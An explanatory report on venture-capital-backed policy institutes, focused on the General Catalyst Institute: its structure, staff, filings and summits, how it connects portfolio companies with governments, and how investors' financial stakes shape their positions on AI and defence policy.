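# Venture-capital-backed policy institutes and AI governance

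## What is a venture-capital-backed policy institute?

In September 2024, the American venture capital firm General Catalyst launched the General Catalyst Institute, which advises governments on AI, health care, defence, manufacturing and energy. The firm described the institute as "a facilitator between government and entrepreneurs". In the same announcement, its chief executive, Hemant Taneja, named several companies the firm had backed, including the weapons maker Anduril and the French AI developer Mistral.

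An investor-backed policy institute is a body that investors founded or mainly fund, and that produces policy advice under an institute's name or form. The General Catalyst Institute is one example. The people who pay for the advice own stakes in companies that the policy will affect. How concerning this is depends partly on how venture capital firms earn their money.

### How a venture capital firm earns its money

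A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors and buys stakes in young companies, called its portfolio companies, hoping to sell the stakes for more. Most of the outside money comes from institutions such as pension funds, university endowments and sovereign wealth funds. They commit it to a fund, a partnership with a fixed life of about ten years, and let the firm choose the companies.

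The yearbook of the National Venture Capital Association, the industry's American trade association, describes the usual terms (NVCA 2026). The firm charges a management fee of about 2 percent of the committed money each year, so a $1 billion fund brings in $20 million a year regardless of how its investments perform. The firm's partners also keep carried interest, typically 20 percent of the fund's profits once they pass an agreed minimum. If that $1 billion fund doubled its investors' money, the carried interest would be about $200 million, roughly as much as ten years of fees, and the fees have to cover salaries and offices. The United States taxes carried interest at up to 23.8 percent, compared with up to 37 percent for the fee, according to the Tax Policy Center's *The Tax Treatment of Carried Interest*.

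A venture capital fund's profits come from very few companies. NYU Entrepreneurial Institute's *Understanding VC Fund Structure & Economics* (2025) reports that 75 percent of startups fail to return their investors' capital. In a typical portfolio of ten, one or two produce nearly all the gain, and the fund needs them to return ten to a hundred times the investment. The fund therefore has much more to lose from a law that burdens its most successful company, which could wipe out the partners' carried interest, than from one that burdens an average startup.

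Venture investors can also reasonably expect to wait seven to ten years for a return, and some funds run well past their planned ten years. Among American companies that listed on the stock market in 2025, the median time from first venture funding to listing was 7.85 years, a record according to NVCA. A firm that bought into an AI company in 2024 may still own the stake in 2032, so it has reason to care about rules that legislators have barely begun to draft.

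AI also accounted for 65.4 percent of the value of American venture deals in 2025, up from 10.1 percent in 2015. A few very large deals inflate the 2025 figure, and AI's share of the number of deals was 39.4 percent. Still, nearly all large venture firms probably have a stake in AI rules. They won't necessarily want the same rules, since an investor in a big AI developer might favor requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford.

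### Five kinds of policy body

Investors' views reach governments through several kinds of organisation, which outsiders easily confuse. Asking who funds each one, who makes its decisions and whom it represents helps to tell them apart.

| Body | Who pays | Who decides | For whom it speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent think tank | Donors and grant-makers, ideally many | Its own board and researchers | Itself |
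| Trade association | Member firms, through dues | A board of people from member firms | The industry |
| Lobbying firm | A client | The client | The client |
| In-house policy team | The investment firm | The firm's partners | The firm |
| Investor-backed institute | One investor or a few | The firm's partners, or a nonprofit's board | Often unclear |

GovAI, an AI policy think tank that began at Yale University in 2016, publishes research and has submitted comments to US federal agencies since 2022, according to GovAI (2026). An agency that asks for comments may well receive one from GovAI and one from an investor-backed institute, and the two will look much alike. Readers can't tell from the text of a comment whether an institute is "independent", because that depends on who funds and controls it.

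The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) is the clearest example of a trade association. Its dues depend on how much a firm has raised over the past ten years. They range from $500 for the smallest firms to $35,000 at $1 billion, plus $5,000 for each further $500 million, so a firm with $10 billion would owe $125,000 a year. The board consists of investors from member firms, and its chair is from Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest. Members can also join an advisory committee on AI. In March 2025 the association filed a comment on the Trump administration's planned AI strategy, and it describes itself as the "voice of the U.S. venture capital and startup community" (NVCA, 2025). It also protects its members' own income, and in 2025 it successfully opposed proposals to tax carried interest at the ordinary rate.

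Trade associations also introduce companies to officials, so that service alone does not distinguish an institute. NVCA (2025) offers its members meetings with members of Congress and "economic opportunities for your portfolio companies". Unlike an institute with a single parent, however, an association has to find positions that competing firms can share.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Activities* defines a lobbying firm as a person or entity that lobbies for a client other than itself. It also counts research as lobbying activity if the research was intended, when written, for use in contacts with officials, so writing papers does not by itself make lobbying scholarship.

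An in-house team speaks openly for the investor, so readers know whose opinion they are getting. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published under their own names on their firm's website, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies "the #1 threat" to startups.

General Catalyst once worked in this way too. In December 2023 Teresa Carlson, a former Amazon and Microsoft executive, spoke at a Senate forum on AI and national security. In *Teresa Carlson, General Catalyst Speaker Statement* (Carlson, 2023), she introduced herself as being with the firm and described it as one of the largest investors in emerging AI. Nine months later she was president of its institute. Her employer was still the same kind of firm, with the same kinds of investments, but she could now address governments as the head of a policy institute.

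That is why the last cell of the table says "often unclear". At its launch, the General Catalyst Institute presented itself to governments as a "trusted partner" working for the resilience of whole societies. On the institute's current page, General Catalyst lists what it does for founders and portfolio companies, including "Advocacy Engagement" and "Market Access and Shaping". An organisation can sincerely do both, but an official who takes the institute's advice is taking it from an adviser that also serves the firm's portfolio companies.

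### A unit inside the firm, or a separate nonprofit

Investor-backed institutes come in two legal forms. The first is a unit inside the investment firm, such as the General Catalyst Institute, which "is part of General Catalyst", according to its *The Summit on U.S. Resilience* (2025). General Catalyst's *Fostering Policies for a More Globally Resilient World* (2024) announced that the institute's first two leaders had joined the firm full-time, and George Mason University's *Teresa Carlson* lists Carlson as a member of the firm's operating committee. Taneja chairs the institute's advisory board. This structure has no separate authority that could overrule the firm.

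The second form is a nonprofit that investors found or fund but that is a separate legal entity with its own board. In the United States, it is usually one of the types of organisation listed in section 501(c) of the tax code. A charity under section 501(c)(3) can offer its donors a tax deduction, but lobbying may not be a substantial part of what it does. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) explains that some charities can elect a numerical limit instead: 20 percent of the first $500,000 they spend, 15 percent of the second $500,000, 10 percent of the third and 5 percent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million in lobbying. An institute with a budget of $2 million that elected this limit could spend $250,000 a year on lobbying and would owe tax on anything above that. Social welfare organisations, under section 501(c)(4), and trade associations,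 under section 501(c)(6), may lobby without limit in support of their purpose, but their donors cannot take the charitable deduction.

The limit on lobbying by charities covers only attempts to influence legislation. As Chung notes, it generally excludes nonpartisan research, testimony that a legislature has officially requested, and contact with executive agencies about anything other than legislation. Those agencies make a great deal of AI policy, so a charity could answer every agency's call for comments without using any of its lobbying allowance.

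An investment firm that runs its own policy unit faces no cap on its lobbying, but it pays for that lobbying out of taxed income. A business cannot deduct what it spends on influencing legislation, or on directly approaching certain executive-branch officials about their official actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deductibility of Corporate Campaign Expenditures* (2012).

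The two forms also hide different things. Nonprofits generally file an annual return, Form 990, which the public can read, so outsiders can see roughly what the organisation spends. They often cannot see who gave the money: a private foundation must reveal its large donors, while other charities may black out the names and the remaining types need not report them to the tax authority in the first place. With a unit inside a firm it is the other way round. Everybody knows who pays for the General Catalyst Institute, but the firm files no Form 990 for it, and nobody outside can look up its budget. (Lobbying law adds duties of its own, which depend on what people do more than on the legal form.)

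### What they try to influence, and where they get in

AI governance guidance means the laws, standards, codes, official plans and voluntary commitments that set out what AI developers and users must or should do. One can rank these by legal force.

- **Laws and regulations** bind companies directly. The European Union's AI Act is the main example.
- **Harmonised standards** are European technical standards. Nobody has to follow one, but a company that does enjoys a presumption that it has met the law, and a company that does not must prove its compliance some other way.
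- **Official codes and frameworks** describe good practice. The AI risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST is voluntary.
- **Official plans and executive orders** mostly instruct the government's own agencies.
- **Voluntary pledges** rest on a company's word and its reputation.

However, a policy's legal force is a poor guide to its importance. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 placed no general duty on AI companies. But according to NVCA, federal purchasing policy directed agencies to favour AI systems that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", which gives startups that hope to sell to the government a strong reason to meet those criteria. Similarly, engineers on a standards committee may have more influence over the cost of complying with a law than the legislators who passed it.

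Outsiders can take part in policymaking at several points. The most open is the consultation, which in the United States is often a request for information, in which an agency publicly asks for written views before it acts. Anyone may respond, and the responses usually become public. The General Catalyst Institute has responded to several, including one from the White House on AI regulation, and has commented on Britain's proposed rules on cryptoassets. Testimony requires an invitation from a legislative committee. The institute's page lists one such appearance, on AI regulation before a House subcommittee, although the witness was a managing director of the investment firm.

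Standards committees work through long technical meetings, which favours organisations that can spare an expert for months. Organisations without a seat can still publish commentary, as the institute did when it mapped the standards under the EU AI Act and judged how well they suit startups. Governments also appoint outsiders to advisory boards, and former officials join institutes' committees. For example, a former chief operating officer of the CIA was a founding member of the institute's committee on defence and risk.

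Institutes also host summits, where they choose the guests. For a two-hour event in a Washington hotel in November 2025, the General Catalyst Institute announced a lineup that included the head of the federal agency that runs Medicare, the third-ranking Republican in the House of Representatives, company founders and General Catalyst's chief executive. This kind of access is much harder to study than written comments, which others can read and answer, because a conversation at a reception usually leaves no record.

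### A short test

In most cases, an organisation is a venture-capital-backed policy institute if investors founded it or supply most of its money, and if it gives governments policy advice under an institute's name or form rather than speaking openly for a firm, a client or an industry.

The General Catalyst Institute easily meets both criteria. An investment firm created it and runs it, and Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024), recorded around the launch, gives one of its purposes as "to shape global AI policy". Andreessen Horowitz's in-house team fails the second criterion, even though it has the same sort of financial interest. This is a weakness of the test, since a firm could change whether its policy staff qualify by rebranding them. Any fair account of these institutes also has to cover investors' other policy work.

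Venture Forward is a more doubtful case. It is a charity that supports the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). NVCA's *2024 Member Guide* (2024) states that the charity is funded by tax-deductible donations and receives none of the association's dues. Its donors include venture firms, so it arguably qualifies on the first question. But it provides training and not policy advice, so it falls outside the subject. More than 5,150 people have taken its course on venture investing since 2019, and its other programmes offer mentoring and help with raising funds. It would fall within the subject if it began to publish papers on AI regulation. As a charity of this type, it could keep its donors' names out of the public filing, though the association's yearbook already names a few, including the bank SVB and the consultancy Deloitte.

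## What does the General Catalyst Institute do?

The General Catalyst Institute grew out of an investment idea. In February 2023 Hemant Taneja, General Catalyst's chief executive, and the journalist Fareed Zakaria published an article on great-power competition, arguing that countries and companies would start to care less about efficiency and more about safety and control in their most critical industries. The firm calls this "global resilience" and made it an investment theme, covering industries including defence, energy, health care and manufacturing. Investing in these industries is difficult because governments regulate all of them and are often a major customer.

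In April 2023 General Catalyst took on Teresa Carlson as an adviser. The firm's *Introducing Our Newest Catalyst Advisors* (2023) explains that the work required an ability to "navigate, sell and build trust with government partners". Carlson had done this for two decades. She led Microsoft's business with the US federal government, and in 2010 she founded the division of Amazon Web Services that sells cloud computing to governments worldwide.

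In July 2024 General Catalyst announced that Carlson would join full-time to run a "global policy, advocacy, and advisory effort". It added that she and Maryam Mujica, its new head of public policy, understood the "return on investment" from giving policymakers the technology sector's research and perspective, but did not specify who would receive that return.

The institute launched two months later, with four priorities, which General Catalyst set out roughly as follows:

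- work with governments on policies that help startups and new technologies contribute to resilience;
- build lasting partnerships with governments, charities, academics and other experts;
- educate governments about the most important new technologies;
- give startups policy guidance and tools so that they can "grow and innovate responsibly".

Only the last of these is mainly a service to companies. The institute's first projects were to include recommendations to governments on "responsible AI policy."

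### Who runs it

Carlson was the institute's first president. According to General Catalyst, her work for the firm already included a seat on the board of Commure, a health software company, and observer roles at Collaborative Robotics and Mark43, which sells software to police departments. She therefore already had duties to particular companies when she joined the institute, and at least one of those companies depends on government customers.

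Mujica had succeeded Carlson by November 2026. The date of the handover does not appear to be public, and George Mason University calls Carlson the "founding president". Mujica is a lawyer who served at the State Department and on the White House's National Security Council around the time of the Arab Spring. Her General Catalyst biography, *Maryam Mujica*, then lists jobs on the policy teams of Twitter, Google, Shopify and the travel company Booking Holdings. Unlike Carlson, who made her career selling technology to governments, Mujica has built hers on representing technology companies to them.

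At the launch, General Catalyst also announced two advisory bodies. One, the Responsible Defense and Risk Committee, was to offer "guidance and recommendations" on responsible innovation and risk management. Its founding members were Andrew Makridis, the former CIA chief operating officer, and Rich Gross, a retired brigadier general who had been legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The firm gave the committee no stated power to block a position or publish a dissent.

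The other body is the advisory board, which Taneja chairs. General Catalyst promised "distinguished experts" but named no members besides Taneja. An outside chair could resign publicly if the institute gave governments bad advice, but Taneja is unlikely to do so. The firm's current page for the institute mentions neither body, and it is unclear whether either still meets.

### Money, staff and offices

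The institute is a unit of the firm and does not seem to have its own legal identity. General Catalyst registers to lobby under the names of other companies, so someone searching for the institute by name could easily miss the firm's entries in Ohio and Germany. Ohio's Joint Legislative Ethics Committee, which keeps the state's lobbying register, lists the employer as General Catalyst Group Management, LLC. The German entry is for La Famiglia GmbH, a Berlin company that advises the same management company.

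The institute does not publish its budget. The German entry, Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), shows that La Famiglia spent between €170,001 and €180,000 on lobbying in 2025, for the equivalent of 1.25 full-time posts. This figure is a poor guide to the institute's costs because it covers one country, and the five people the company lists as lobbyists include investors as well as Linda Jäck, who works on European AI policy at the institute.

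One of the investors is Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, the firm's head of Europe. She sits on the boards of the AI developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, according to General Catalyst's *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*. The only specific proposal in the Bundestag entry is a paper she wrote with several others, sent to the German parliament in March 2025. It called for European investment in drones, military AI and electronic warfare. La Famiglia states in the register that it does not set out to represent the interests of individual portfolio companies, but Helsing would be an obvious beneficiary of such investment.

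The firm can afford an institute. A month after the launch, it had raised about $8 billion (Garfinkle, 2024, *General Catalyst’s Hemant Taneja on AI, LPs, and raising around $8 billion*). At the industry's usual 2 percent fee, that would bring in $160 million a year, although General Catalyst's actual terms are private. A policy staff of twenty at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year. The management fees presumably pay for the institute, but the firm has not said so.

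Nor has it published a headcount. Its website carries profiles of at least eight people at the institute, Mujica included, and most of them came from government:

- Charlotte Rock, who leads on health policy, spent more than eight years in the US Senate and oversaw reforms to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.
- Jonathan Clifford, who leads on national security, worked for the House Intelligence Committee on technology legislation.
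- Alex Allaire, who leads on finance and energy, was a fellow under Tom Emmer, the third-ranking Republican in the House.
- Delany Higgins, who runs projects with founders, advised the White House on economic security.
- Linda Jaeck (the German register spells her name Jäck) worked on digital policy at the European Parliament.

The other two are Peter Nonis, who handles communications and came from a business council, and Jakob Mökander, who leads European and British policy. Of the institute's staff, Mökander comes closest to being an AI governance scholar. He holds an Oxford doctorate in the subject, developed a framework for auditing large language models, and ran a team at the Tony Blair Institute that advised political leaders in more than 40 countries.

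Mujica, Rock and Allaire are in Washington, Mökander is in London and Jaeck is in Berlin. General Catalyst has announced an expansion to India, after launches in the United States and Britain. The firm has offices in all these regions, and the institute probably shares them, since it seems to publish no separate address.

### Two accounts of its purpose

The launch statement presented the institute to governments as a "trusted partner". In November 2026, General Catalyst still wrote that the institute works with policymakers, but all nine of the services it listed were for founders and portfolio companies. Besides advocacy, they include "Policy Intelligence and Strategy" and "Stakeholder Management", which any lobbying firm might offer. The firm does not define "Market Access and Shaping", but it presumably means helping a company enter a market and influencing the rules or demand there.

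General Catalyst describes the institute's mission more bluntly in an undated job advertisement for a Washington post, *Social Media & Policy Partnerships Director*, as ensuring that important companies can "navigate and shape the policy environments that will define their success". It argues that closer alignment between business and government produces growth and benefits society. Milken Institute's *Hemant Taneja* lists flexible capital, access to markets and the General Catalyst Institute's policy expertise among the "powerful advantages" that General Catalyst gives the founders it backs.

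The institute was probably meant to serve both governments and the firm's portfolio from the start. The firm was already writing about selling to governments in 2023 and about advocacy in July 2024. In the month of the launch, Audioboom's *Hemant Taneja, CEO and Managing Director of General Catalyst, and Teresa Carlson* (2024), the summary of a podcast interview, described two jobs for the institute: shaping AI policy guidance around the world and connecting the firm's portfolio to governments. The formal launch statement gave more space to the policy work, which governments would like better.

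The institute's staff work on public policy and also support companies and the firm's investments. According to his profile, Mökander helps founders build companies and advises governments on innovation. Rock works with Congress and the health agencies on policy and coordinates federal engagement for the firm's health investments.

### What it has produced

General Catalyst's page for the institute lists three reports and 14 shorter entries for filings, statements and similar work. One entry, a response to the White House written with the portfolio company Transfyr, appears twice, under health and under finance. Counting it only under health leaves 16 items. The table sorts them by subject, using the firm's own labels where it gives them.

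| Subject | Reports and studies | Filings and letters | Testimony | Endorsements of bills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Health | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Finance | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Defence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Energy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Manufacturing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Public procurement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **9** | **1** | **1** | **16** |

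Five of the 16 items, or 31 percent, are about AI: a letter and a filing to the White House, the House testimony, a study of the standards under the EU AI Act, and a report with the Middle East Institute on AI in the Gulf. Including one of the health filings, on the use of AI in clinical care, raises the share to 38 percent. AI is a large part of the institute's work but well short of a majority, and health matters just as much.

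More than half of the items are filings and letters, eight of them to American bodies and one to Britain's financial regulator. This makes the institute look more like a government affairs office that sometimes publishes than a think tank, whose main product is research. Two of the filings directly concern General Catalyst's portfolio. One is the Transfyr response, and the other is advice to the Food and Drug Administration on how venture firms and their companies could get better access to its contracts. To its credit, General Catalyst says so in both.

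The longer reports propose broader programmes. The European procurement report starts from the claim that Europe spends €2.6 trillion a year on public purchasing and that startups win barely 1 percent of it. The defence report recommends ten actions for getting new technology to soldiers faster, and the health report promotes "value-based care". In each case the reform would plausibly help the public and would also enlarge the market for companies that General Catalyst partly owns.

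These counts give a short letter the same weight as a long study. The list continues behind a "View More" button, so the totals are a minimum, and the German defence paper is not among the items shown. The table also leaves out the institute's summit and private meetings, which may matter more than anything it has written. The institute has a national security lead and set up a committee on the subject, so defence could be a much bigger part of its work than one item in 16.

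### The case for the institute

In their launch interview with Washington AI Network, Taneja and Carlson gave helping governments as one reason for the institute. Officials have to regulate and buy technologies that they often don't understand, and Taneja said that the institute would help them "create their own capabilities around AI". General Catalyst has backed more than 800 businesses, so it can tell a defence ministry what several competing startups are able to build, while a salesperson from one of those startups would describe a single product. Carlson said that defence and intelligence agencies were asking for this kind of access.

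The rest of the case concerns startups. Much of the cost of complying with a regulation is fixed. If compliance takes $300,000 of legal work, a startup that spends $3 million a year must use a tenth of its budget, while a large technology company would barely notice the expense. The large company also has staff to read draft laws and answer consultations, which a startup with 20 engineers usually lacks. Agencies then hear mostly from incumbents and may write rules that only incumbents can afford to follow. A shared policy staff lets hundreds of small companies split the cost of presenting their views to agencies. Carlson particularly worried that every American state and every country would regulate AI differently, which would multiply the fixed costs.

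She did not argue against all regulation. She recalled that when she was at Amazon, technology companies released facial recognition before any rules existed, governments became alarmed, and Amazon had to stop and ask for help creating standards. She concluded that "going a little bit slower to go faster" can be wise. Taneja similarly complained that his own industry tends to ignore policymakers until a product has succeeded and deal with the problems afterwards. If the institute persuades founders to think about the consequences of their products earlier, it will give the public something a conventional lobbying firm probably would not.

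This is a good argument for someone doing the job, but a weaker one for an investor doing it. The institute serves companies that General Catalyst has backed, which already have money from one of the largest venture firms in the world. A startup with a small investor, or none, needs policy staff even more but does not get any. The portfolio in General Catalyst's job advertisement also includes Anthropic and Anduril, which have their own policy teams and little need for another.

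The argument about ignorant officials has a similar weakness, because the officials who know least about a technology have the most to learn from the institute but are also the least able to notice when its teaching favours General Catalyst's portfolio companies. Governments could reduce the problem by hiring their own technical experts or by checking the institute's advice with people who hold no stakes in those companies.

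## How do portfolio companies reach governments through an institute, and what does the investor gain?

In July 2025 the General Catalyst Institute took leaders from seven portfolio companies to meet officials at the Pentagon, the White House and Congress. One of the companies, Senra Systems, makes wire harnesses for military aircraft such as the F-16. Another, Onebrief, sells software for planning military operations. Most startups would find it very hard to arrange these meetings themselves. The meetings come fairly late in the service, which starts when someone at the institute reads a new government document and notices that a portfolio company could benefit from it.

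### From a new policy to a sales pitch

The Trump administration invited the institute to the launch of its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Five weeks later General Catalyst published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which told founders where to look for business. The agency that handles much of the federal government's purchasing was to run an "AI procurement toolbox", and the Pentagon was to give every employee access to advanced language models. The piece also noted that AI training would count as tax-free educational assistance, a reason for employers to pay for it that a startup with 20 engineers could easily have missed.

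General Catalyst also advised founders on how to use the opening. It told defence companies to get to know the offices that run large purchasing programmes, and health companies to compare states' regulations before choosing where to start. It told manufacturers to "emphasize job creation and workforce augmentation, not replacement", and to match their message to the administration's wish to bring factories home. When an official hears the same argument from several founders, it may have come from their investor.

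According to General Catalyst's founder playbook, *How to Build Critical Technologies for National Security*, defence companies also get help from the firm's Responsible Defense and Risk Committee, which works alongside its investment team.

### Writing to the White House with Transfyr

Once a company knows what it wants, the institute can help it write the request. Transfyr, which responded to the White House jointly with the institute, records how scientists actually work in the laboratory and turns the recordings into machine-readable data. General Catalyst led Transfyr's $25 million first funding round, according to Pulse 2.0's *Transfyr Raises $25 Million Seed Led By General Catalyst*.

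General Catalyst's list of filings gives neither the date nor the title of the request that the two answered. It was probably the White House science office's November 2025 request on how to speed up American science, since that topic fits Transfyr's business. If so, they were among many respondents. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Science Community Weighs in on Federal Plans to Accelerate US Innovation* that the office received more than 12,000 comments, many of which asked for steadier funding and fewer regulatory hurdles.

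A joint filing gives the institute a concrete example from a working company and lets the company present its own problem as a national one. Federal money for better laboratory records might well help science, and it would also enlarge Transfyr's market. Transfyr probably needs little help reaching officials, though, because one of its two founders, Renee Wegrzyn, was the first director of ARPA-H, the federal agency that funds ambitious health research, and presumably already knows many people in Washington.

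### Meetings, a summit and the buyer

For the July 2025 trip, General Catalyst's *Innovating for Resilience* (2025) announced five priorities but listed only four:

- buy from new manufacturers at scale, using the $150 billion for defence in that year's budget law;
- make cybersecurity certification, security clearances and access to secure facilities quicker and cheaper for new suppliers;
- use more autonomous machines in military logistics, including "robotic depots";
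- add safeguards so that emerging companies can compete fairly.

Any defence startup could benefit from faster clearances. The request about logistics more directly concerns two of the seven companies on the trip, Cobot and Standard Bots, which build robots for such work. The firm reported that every senior official was "deeply curious" about the companies, though being curious is far from placing an order.

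The summit in November 2025 put founders and officials on the same programme. Of the 11 speakers the General Catalyst Institute announced, four were officials or members of Congress, four ran companies and three worked for General Catalyst. Dino Mavrookas, whose company Saronic builds autonomous naval vessels, appeared alongside Rob Wittman, vice-chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. The head of Ostium, a crypto trading platform, appeared alongside the director of the White House's council on digital assets. The institute said it was bringing founders to Washington "to meet the relevant policymakers".

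After the meeting, defence startups often fail to turn an official's interest into a purchase, because an armed force pays for a small trial and then has no budget line for buying the product in quantity. In Europe, the institute runs a programme called SPARTA to address this. General Catalyst's *From Orbit to Factory Floor* (2026) describes the programme's purpose as making the routes to a contract easier to understand and speeding up the move from trial to funded programme, but names no contract that has resulted from it.

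A well-funded company with a product that the military wants can evidently succeed without an institute. General Catalyst's best example of a quick sale came before its institute existed. In her 2023 statement to the Senate forum, Carlson said that less than three years after Helsing was founded, the German government had chosen it, with Airbus and Saab, to modernise the Eurofighter jet. General Catalyst had led a €209 million investment in Helsing that year.

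### The defence report

An institute can also try to change how governments buy, which could help many companies at once. In February 2026 the General Catalyst Institute published *U.S. Resilient Defense*, a report with ten recommended actions. According to Axios' *U.S. must overhaul military readiness and tech metrics, report urges* (2026), the main ones concern how the Pentagon judges its equipment. The institute wants a composite readiness index that prioritises what commanders report about field performance, how much equipment they have and how well it works with other services' equipment. Weapons that regularly score badly would be modernised or scrapped. The institute also wants compulsory testing against simulated attacks, including electronic and cyber attacks.

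On the day of publication, General Catalyst's *Realizing Resilience* (2026) advised founders to present their products as replacements for existing equipment and to give military leaders a "reason to retire old hardware". So the index would identify the equipment to retire, and portfolio companies would be ready to sell replacements. The index could still help soldiers, who are better off if the Pentagon knows which of their radios fail under jamming, and compulsory testing would expose weak products from both startups and established contractors.

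Another recommendation is more obviously connected to the firm's business. The institute asked the Pentagon to formalise a "venture-capital-as-a-prime" model and to teach contracting officers more about private markets. A prime contractor holds the main contract with the government and hires other companies to do parts of the work. Axios does not explain how a venture firm would do this, but presumably it would combine several portfolio companies' products into one offer. The firm would then help choose suppliers that it partly owns. A startup with no venture investor would gain nothing from this, and might find it harder to sell directly.

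### The European procurement study

In Europe the institute's complaint is that public buyers hardly use startups at all. Its study sets out four pillars, or groups of reforms, to turn the €2.6 trillion that Europe spends each year on public purchasing into a source of growth for young companies. Startups win about 1 percent, or €26 billion. If their share rose to 2 percent, they would collect another €26 billion a year without governments spending any more. (The right share is certainly far below 100 percent, because a lot of this money goes on things like roads and hospital buildings, which few startups sell.)

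In defence, General Catalyst wants European buyers to offer multi-year frameworks, credible purchase commitments, and a clear path from trial to funded programme. It argues that private money will follow. That is likely, since a guaranteed customer removes much of an investor's risk, but some of that risk passes to taxpayers, who are committed to paying even if the product is mediocre.

The business school IESE also found that public procurement in the EU tends to favour established suppliers, that only about a tenth of it goes on innovation, and that paperwork and slow payment deter young technology companies. *Achieving the Digital Double Dividend* (2025), from the Brussels think tank The Lisbon Council, reports that government agencies supplied 37 percent of European venture capital in 2023, against around 4 percent in the United States. European governments are therefore paying to create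 startups from which they rarely buy.

In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a reform that would meet some of these complaints. According to its announcement, *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*, a single regulation would cut the number of purchasing procedures from five to three, give buyers more room to negotiate and create a special procedure for innovative products. The institute would welcome most of this, but so would many other groups, so the proposal is weak evidence that the institute had any effect.

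### What a contract or a rule is worth to the investor

General Catalyst was looking for companies that work with governments well before it had an institute. Fortune (2021) reported that it had made "civic tech" an area of investment. These are some of the companies it has backed:

| Company | Product | Use by governments |
|---|---|---|
| Helsing | Military AI and autonomous aircraft | Modernising Germany's Eurofighters |
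| Anduril | Weapons and military software | Defence |
| ICEYE | Radar satellites | Watching borders and movements in Europe |
| Senra Systems | Wire harnesses | Parts for military aircraft |
| Onebrief | Planning software | Military command |
| Mark43 | Police software | Police departments |

In a hypothetical example, a fund owns 10 percent of a company, and a public contract adds $500 million to the company's value. The fund's stake rises in value by $50 million. If the fund's profits have already passed the agreed minimum, the partners keep a fifth of the gain, or $10 million, and the outside investors get the other $40 million. Nobody receives any of it until the fund sells its stake, and the company's value could fall before then.

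The institute's contribution is only the amount by which it raises the chance of winning the contract. If its introductions raise that chance by five percentage points, they are worth $2.5 million to the fund on average and $500,000 to the partners. A policy staff of twenty might cost $6 million a year, as estimated earlier, so the partners would need twelve such opportunities a year for their carried interest to cover it. This seems achievable for a firm that has backed more than 800 startups (Bhargava, 2025, *Testimony of Mr. Marc Bhargava*), though most of those startups do not sell to governments.

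Now suppose a rule would reduce the value of 100 portfolio companies by $10 million each, and the firm's funds own 10 percent of each company.

| | One contract | One rule |
|---|---|---|
| Companies affected | 1 | 100 |
| Change in value per company | +$500 million | −$10 million |
| Total change in value | +$500 million | −$1 billion |
| The funds' 10 percent | +$50 million | −$100 million |
| The partners' fifth | +$10 million | −$20 million |

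The rule barely matters to any one company by comparison with the contract, but it matters twice as much to the partners.

Some gains do not fit in the table. Founders can often choose between investors, and a firm that offers them meetings at the Pentagon may win deals it would otherwise lose. General Catalyst's *FAMIGLIA* advertises a network where founders and policymakers meet, and lists the institute next to the firm's wealth management service. General Catalyst also promised founders that direct access would help them understand "what's coming next" in policy, and an investor could use the same knowledge to decide which companies to back.

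### Why the investor pays when no startup would

If a campaign against the rule cost $1.5 million and had a 10 percent chance of success, each company's expected saving would be $1 million, so none of them would pay for the campaign alone. Together, the 100 companies would have an expected saving of $100 million for the same $1.5 million.

The economist Mancur Olson explained this kind of failure in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If everybody in a group will enjoy a benefit regardless of who paid for it, each member is tempted to let the others pay. Large groups therefore often fail to act even when acting would benefit every member. Olson thought a group could escape this problem if one member had a big enough stake to pay for everything itself, or if an organisation gave contributors something nobody else could get.

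A venture firm's stake is big enough to justify paying for the campaign. In the example, its partners would save $2 million on average, which is more than the campaign costs, and its outside investors would save another $8 million. Startups outside its portfolio would also benefit, without paying anything. The institute's introductions are also somewhat like Olson's private reward, because founders get them only by selling the firm a share of their company.

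Olson's theory applies much less well to contracts, because the company that wins one keeps the benefit and so has a strong reason to pursue the contract with its own money. The institute can still help, since once it knows an official, introducing another company to them costs almost nothing.

However, the people whom a rule protects also have a collective action problem, and usually a worse one. If the rule in the example would prevent $2 billion of harm to 100 million people, it is worth $20 to each of them, which is too little to make anyone lobby for it. The venture firm's campaign would then make society worse off, because the rule's benefits are twice its cost to the companies. Solving the startups' collective action problem is only clearly an improvement if somebody also represents everyone else.

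### When portfolio companies want different things

The portfolio companies discussed so far all wanted the same policy, but in AI their interests will often differ. General Catalyst's guide to the Action Plan discusses Anthropic, which develops large models, together with companies that apply AI, such as Hippocratic AI, which makes AI agents for low-risk patient services. Companies that build products on other people's models want those models to be cheap, and they benefit when developers release them for anyone to download and run. A developer that sells access to its models has the opposite interest. The guide somewhat blurs this difference by presenting Anthropic as well placed to benefit while the government seeks "alternatives to closed models", although Anthropic's own models are closed.

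Portfolio companies may also disagree about who should pay for a safety rule. Suppose a legislature can require either a developer or its customers to test a model, and testing costs $100 million either way. An investor that owns 1 percent of the developer and 10 percent of each customer loses $1 million if the developer pays and $10 million if the customers do. It will prefer a rule that makes the developer test, but would prefer the opposite if its stakes were reversed. Its preference does not depend on who would do the testing better, which is what the legislature most needs to know.

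Portfolio companies' interests also differ by region. In August 2025 General Catalyst encouraged founders to use American embassies and trade missions to sell to allied countries, and suggested that Saronic could become those countries' "default choice" for naval systems. Six months later it argued that Europe needs its own military technology, and praised ICEYE for freeing governments from "reliance on non-European infrastructure". Each position suits some of its companies. But the European Commission's procurement proposal includes a preference for European suppliers, which would probably help Helsing at the expense of Anduril, two portfolio companies that both build autonomous combat aircraft.

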